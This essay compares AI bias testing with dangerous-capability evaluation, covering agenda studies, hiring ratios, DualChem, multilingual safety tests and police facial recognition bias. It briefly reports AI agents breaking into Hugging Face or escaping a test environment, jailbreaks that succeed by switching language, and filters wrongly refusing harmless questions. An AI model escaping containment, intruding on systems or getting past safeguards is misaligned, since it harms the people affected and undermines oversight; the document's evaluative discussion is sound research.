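News coverage gives little support to the idea that talk of extinction has displaced other subjects. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to extract 47,731 negative effects of AI from English-language news in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Societal risks were the most common, followed by risks to legal and other rights. Existential risks came fifth of six categories, ahead only of environmental ones. But the ranking pools nearly three years of articles, so it could hide a few months in 2023 when extinction dominated the news. Paywalls and missing pages also meant that they could not retrieve roughly three-quarters of the articles they had selected.

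A smaller study, *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), did track changes over time. It covers 74 opinion articles about AI published in Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. Concrete, short-term risks were central to 31 articles, and long-term or existential risks to 11. Both kinds of article became more frequent after ChatGPT appeared, but those on short-term risks increased more. No politician in the sample wrote about long-term risk. One of the researchers had written an article in the sample, so a colleague classified it. Its title was a claim that scaremongering about AI hides the real problems.

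Legislators also talked more about AI without obviously dropping ethics. *When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) examines debates from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, Singapore and Switzerland. Discussion of AI surged in all four after ChatGPT's release, and concerns about ethics and regulation drove most of the increase. The emphasis varied, with American politicians stressing defence and those in Singapore linking AI to innovation and jobs.

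In the European Parliament, the main narratives about AI barely changed between 2020 and 2024, according to CAIS's *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which summarises work by Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer. This is compatible with a large increase in speeches about AI, because members can speak more often on the same themes.

Documents that propose or make rules are closer to what governments do than speeches are. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 684 U.S. federal documents about AI, dated between January 2020 and January 2026, by the risks they mention.

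| Risk | Documents that mention it | Of these, documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 48 |
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 37 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 84 | 32 |
| AI that pursues its own goals | 38 | 10 |

Neither agenda dominates the documents. Fewer mention discrimination than cyberattacks and weapons, but for each subject, about 43 per cent of the documents that mention it include detailed measures. Loss of human control, the danger critics most often call speculative, gets the least attention of the six. Because the totals combine three presidencies, they cannot be used to tell whether attention to discrimination faded as cyberattacks became more prominent. They also count failed bills the same as statutes and mostly omit general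 civil rights law, which provides much of the legal protection against discrimination.

### A minister with room for one bill

One kind of risk could still displace the other on a government's agenda even if the public worries about both. Suppose voters rate their concern about biased hiring at 7 out of 10 and about rogue AI at 4, and a year of alarming news then raises the second figure to 6. Concern about hiring has not fallen, but the gap is now one point, and a minister with time for only one AI bill may choose one on frontier models over one on hiring, especially if security officials are asking for it.

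Alarm about rogue AI might instead persuade a prime minister to make room for a broad AI bill that also covers hiring, when a bill on hiring alone would never have reached Parliament. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, treats Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against the idea that concern about one kind of risk distracts individuals from the other, but regards the effect on institutions' agendas and funding as an open question.

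To settle that question, a researcher would need to count how often each subject appears each month on an agenda with limited space, such as a government's legislative programme or a committee's list of inquiries. The researcher would need absolute numbers as well as shares, because a subject's share can fall while its number rises.

The researcher would also need a sudden event that drew attention to only one kind of risk. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026 had nothing to do with discrimination, so it is a better choice than ChatGPT's release, which made people think about every effect of AI at once. If members of parliament asked 40 questions a month about biased software before the break-in and 25 afterwards, that would suggest displacement, provided their questions about other kinds of discrimination held steady. If those questions also became less frequent,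 a summer recess or an election would be a more likely cause.

Finally, the researcher would have to track bills, because a parliament can debate discrimination for years without finding time to pass a law against it.

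## Whether the testing methods of one side serve the other

Competition for staff would matter less if one team could test models for both bias and dangerous abilities. Whether one team can do both depends on what each test requires.

### A discrimination test

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and an employer's ranking software selects 60 of the men and 42 of the women for interview. The women's selection rate divided by the men's is 0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70, which is below the American four-fifths guideline (0.80). The software would have had to select 48 women to reach 0.80.

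An investigator would then ask whether luck could explain the gap. If the software treated both groups alike, a gap this large would appear fewer than 2 times in 100. If there were half as many applicants, and 30 men and 21 women were selected, the ratio would still be 0.70, but luck would produce such a gap around 10 times in 100. Even with all 200 applicants, the underlying ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.53 to 0.93, which includes values above the guideline.

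The ratio also doesn't prove the employer broke the law. More of the men may have been qualified, or the software may measure a skill the job requires. American courts ask whether the practice is job-related and necessary for the business, and British courts ask whether it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

A ratio above 0.80 doesn't prove fairness either. If the software had selected 50 of the 100 women for interviews, the ratio would be 0.83. But if half of the 100 women were Black and only 18 of those Black women were selected, the ratio of their selection rate to the men's would be 0.60.

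### A dangerous-capability evaluation

Testers of dangerous capabilities start with a threat, such as a person with little training who wants to make a toxic chemical. They list the steps this person must complete and look for those where novices usually fail. They then write tasks that resemble these steps without requiring anyone to make the chemical.

Next they try to bring out the model's full ability by weakening its safeguards, giving it tools and letting it try repeatedly. Repeated attempts matter because an attacker who can check the answers needs only one success, and a model that completes a task in 10 per cent of attempts will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 65 per cent of the time.

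Finally, the testers compare the result with a threshold. One possible measure is "uplift", the help a model gives someone beyond what they already know. If 5 of 50 novices can write a workable plan unaided and 20 of another 50 can do so with the model, the uplift is 30 percentage points. A developer or government should decide in advance how much uplift is too much.

DualChem is a chemistry test that the company Scale AI developed with the American testing centre CAISSI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that experts chose its 600 questions because the answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50 per cent accurate, though the best reached about 67 per cent. Even when models recognised that a question could have a harmful use, they usually answered it. The scores measure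 knowledge and caution, but they don't show how much further a novice would get in a laboratory with a model's help.

| Step | Discrimination test | Dangerous-capability evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A group that the law protects | A way to cause severe harm |
| Material | Real decisions or matched applications | Tasks that resemble steps towards the harm |
| Conditions | The software as the employer uses it | Weakened safeguards, extra tools and repeated attempts |
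| Main result | The difference between groups | The best performance testers can bring out |
| Judgement | Whether the user can justify the difference | Whether the ability crosses a threshold |

The test conditions differ because a discrimination tester needs to know how the software normally behaves, while a capability tester needs to know the most an attacker could get from it. One success in 100 attempts at a cyberattack may matter a great deal, but one strange rejection among 100 applicants is weak evidence of bias. A team therefore usually can't answer both questions with the same test run, although it can reuse much of the equipment.

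### Software, hidden data and records

The AI Security Institute (AISI) released its testing software, Inspect, as an open-source tool in 2024. In Inspect, a test has a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that puts them to the model and a "scorer" that marks the answers. An engineer could replace a set of chemistry questions with matched CVs, write a new scorer and keep the logging and the connections to models. Coefficient Systems' matched-CV experiment needed 800 rankings from each model, a small job for such software. AISI also has access to unreleased models, so it would mainly need to add people who know how to design the CVs and interpret gaps in the rankings.

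NIST launched a shared testing platform in July 2026. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* explains that developers can volunteer their models for tests on data that NIST keeps hidden, so they can't train the models on the answers. NIST tests every model on the same data and scores it the same way. The first three tasks cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in videos. None measures bias, but a fairness test could use the same platform.

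Hidden data suits capability testing because the questions may themselves be sensitive. It is harder to use in a discrimination case, where the employer's lawyers would want to examine the test behind the accusation. An independent auditor could inspect the hidden data for both sides. Britain already has an AI assurance market, worth about £1.01 billion in 2024 according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). But independent firms are a relatively small part of it, and many of the roughly 524 companies do assurance work other than such audits.

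NIST also drafted a four-stage method for organisations that want to build their own tests, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The method could help an employer whose use of AI doesn't match any standard test.

Both sides can also share records of failures. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1305* describes biased results from British police facial recognition, and the same database could record an AI agent's escape from a test environment. But such records depend on somebody noticing and reporting the problem.

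### Joint tests in ten languages

Safety institutes in several countries have tested models together, starting with a pilot that the American, British and Singaporean institutes led. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, called the pilot a "proof-of-concept". A later exercise covered AI agents, according to Japan AISI.

The exercise between those two is the most relevant to ethics regulators because it examined whether speakers of different languages get equal protection. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine participants, including AISI, tested two openly downloadable models in ten languages, using up to 699 prompts in each. The prompts covered privacy, violent crime, other crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking", which means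 tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. People who knew each language then judged whether the answers were acceptable.

On average, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's were acceptable. Results in other languages were generally slightly worse than in English, by no more than about 10 to 15 percentage points, although on privacy English did worse than some other languages. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time.

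A security tester can read these results as evidence of a weakness, because an attacker may get past a safeguard by switching to Japanese, and an equality regulator can read them as evidence that Kiswahili speakers get less protection. However, none of the five categories covered discrimination, so the exercise didn't show whether the models treat people of different groups fairly.

It also tested a tool that both sides want to use, a language model that marks other models' answers. The model's marks differed from people's on 18.9 per cent of Japanese answers and 15 per cent of Telugu ones, and on more than 5 per cent in six of the ten languages. Its most common error was to accept an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. A model marking a bias test might similarly accept an answer that starts politely and then demeans someone.

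Vij and colleagues call the findings indicative. They used one run per language for the main results and had few human judges, and some translations fitted the local culture poorly. A gap of a few points between two languages therefore means little, but the low scores on jailbreaking deserve attention.

### The police facial recognition test

British police can try to identify someone in an image, such as a still from a shop's security camera, by comparing it with about 19 million custody photographs. Forces make around 25,000 such searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, describes its test of the software.

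The laboratory used pictures of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and young police cadets) and about 180,000 police photographs, split equally between women and men and between Asian, Black and white people. The right person was among the photographs in 3,513 searches and absent in another 3,914, where any match was therefore false.

The software scores how alike two faces are, and users can set a threshold below which it returns no match. The table gives the percentage of searches that found the right person, and the percentage that returned at least one false match when the person was absent.

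| Threshold | Right person found | False matches, everyone | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.85 | 97.4 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.80 | 99.0 | 2.7 | 9.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 0.75 | 99.5 | 13.1 | 38.5 | 6.2 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.70 | 99.8 | 32.6 | 71.6 | 26.8 | 14.9 | 8.4 |

Mary-Ann Stephenson of the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that false matches reached "up to 9.9%" for Black women. That figure is correct for a threshold of 0.80, but it is not the maximum. The overall rate for Black people at that threshold is 5.5 per cent, which hides a difference between women and men that the laboratory found was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

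Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches, but the software then found the right person more often for some racial groups than for others. It succeeded in 97.9 per cent of searches for Asian people, 91.3 per cent for white people and 86.9 per cent for Black people.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the Home Office and police chiefs would not disclose the threshold that forces use. The Home Office said that, at this threshold, the software finds the right person in over 99 per cent of searches. In the laboratory's results, the software achieves that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, which suggests that police use a threshold where the bias is substantial. The real database is also about 100 times larger than the test set, which gives the software more chances to find a false match at any given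 threshold.

A false match mainly harms the person whose photograph the software returns, since police may treat them as a suspect. The laboratory estimated who would be falsely matched if searches followed the pattern of arrests. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would make up 9 per cent of the top false matches, although they account for about 1 per cent of the arrests. The laboratory also found that the mix of people police search for can affect the demographic balance of false matches more than bias in the software does, so better software alone would not guarantee equal treatment.

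Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. Wilding and Boffey report that the share of searches with a possible match then fell from 56 to 14 per cent. At 25,000 searches a month, that would be a fall from 14,000 searches with possible matches to 3,500. Forces complained, and the chiefs reversed the decision a month later. Some of the lost matches were presumably false, but the published figures don't show how many.

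The EHRC and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can both act on evidence like this, but only if they know about it. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), a deputy commissioner said the office had learned of the bias only the previous week, over a year after police chiefs did. The Home Office has since bought replacement software that it says can run without significant differences between groups. It also plans an independent watchdog for police use of the technology, according to its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

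### What testers cannot borrow

A laboratory can measure false matches but not what officers do with them. The Home Office relied on trained staff to check every match before police acted. In November 2026, police inspectors reported that some investigators didn't know a match was intelligence, not evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). Some users had also uploaded blurred pictures, whereas most of the laboratory's pictures were good.

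Ethics regulators need evidence from real use. The FTC's case against Rite Aid, for example, relied partly on differences in false matches between stores, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. A safety institute testing an unreleased model has no such evidence. McDermid and colleagues' proposal to connect "upstream" model tests with "downstream" uses would give a regulator an earlier warning, but the regulator would still have to collect evidence of what happened to people.

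Legal standards don't transfer easily either. In the joint language test, one prompt asked for help with a supposed copyright violation involving T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada, so helping would have been lawful there. Under discrimination law, the same ratio of 0.70 may be justified for one employer and not for another, whereas a capability threshold can apply to a model whatever its use.

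Specialist knowledge is the hardest thing to share. A statistician can check whether two models' DualChem scores really differ, but it takes a chemist to judge whether a wrong answer would stop someone from making a dangerous substance. Some of this specialist knowledge is classified, and none of it, classified or not, helps to decide whether an employer's scoring criteria are fair.

### When one safeguard weakens another

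In the hiring example, an employer that collected no information on applicants' sex would know only that the software selected 102 of 200 people. That total could come from equal treatment, with 51 selected from each group, or from the actual split of 60 and 42. Collecting less data would therefore hide the gap without reducing it.

Malcolm of the ICO argued that minimising data can create bias. He didn't cite a study, but the claim is plausible because a model trained on few examples of a group may make more mistakes about its members.

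Testers can avoid some of this conflict. The police software test used volunteers who had agreed to share their pictures and personal details, and a matched-CV test doesn't require real applicants. Both methods can reveal bias before an employer or police force has collected records from actual use, though they don't replace those records.

Privacy and fairness can also support each other. The police inspectors found that forces had kept custody photographs they should have deleted. Deleting them would protect the privacy of the people pictured. It would probably also reduce wrongful suspicion, because a smaller database offers fewer chances of a false match.

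Safety filters create a different conflict. DualChem showed that models often answer questions they recognise as risky, so a developer might add a stricter filter. The filter would block some students' harmless questions, and it might misread some dialects more often than others. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh noted a similar problem with methods that reduce toxic speech.

Suppose people send 10,000 harmless questions in each of two dialects, and the filter wrongly blocks 100 in the first and 300 in the second. Speakers of the second dialect get three times as many wrongful refusals, but the four-fifths calculation would compare the shares of questions answered, 97 and 99 per cent, and give a ratio of 0.98, well above the 0.8 threshold. A tester who applied the hiring guideline unchanged would miss the problem, so for filters it makes more sense to compare error rates, as the laboratory did for facial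 recognition.

Loosening the filter for everyone would reduce wrongful refusals but let more dangerous requests through. Loosening it only for the second dialect could give attackers a reason to write in that dialect. A better filter might reduce both kinds of error, but developers would need to test it on harmless and dangerous requests in each dialect, preferably written by people who speak it, because literal translations were not good enough in the joint language test.
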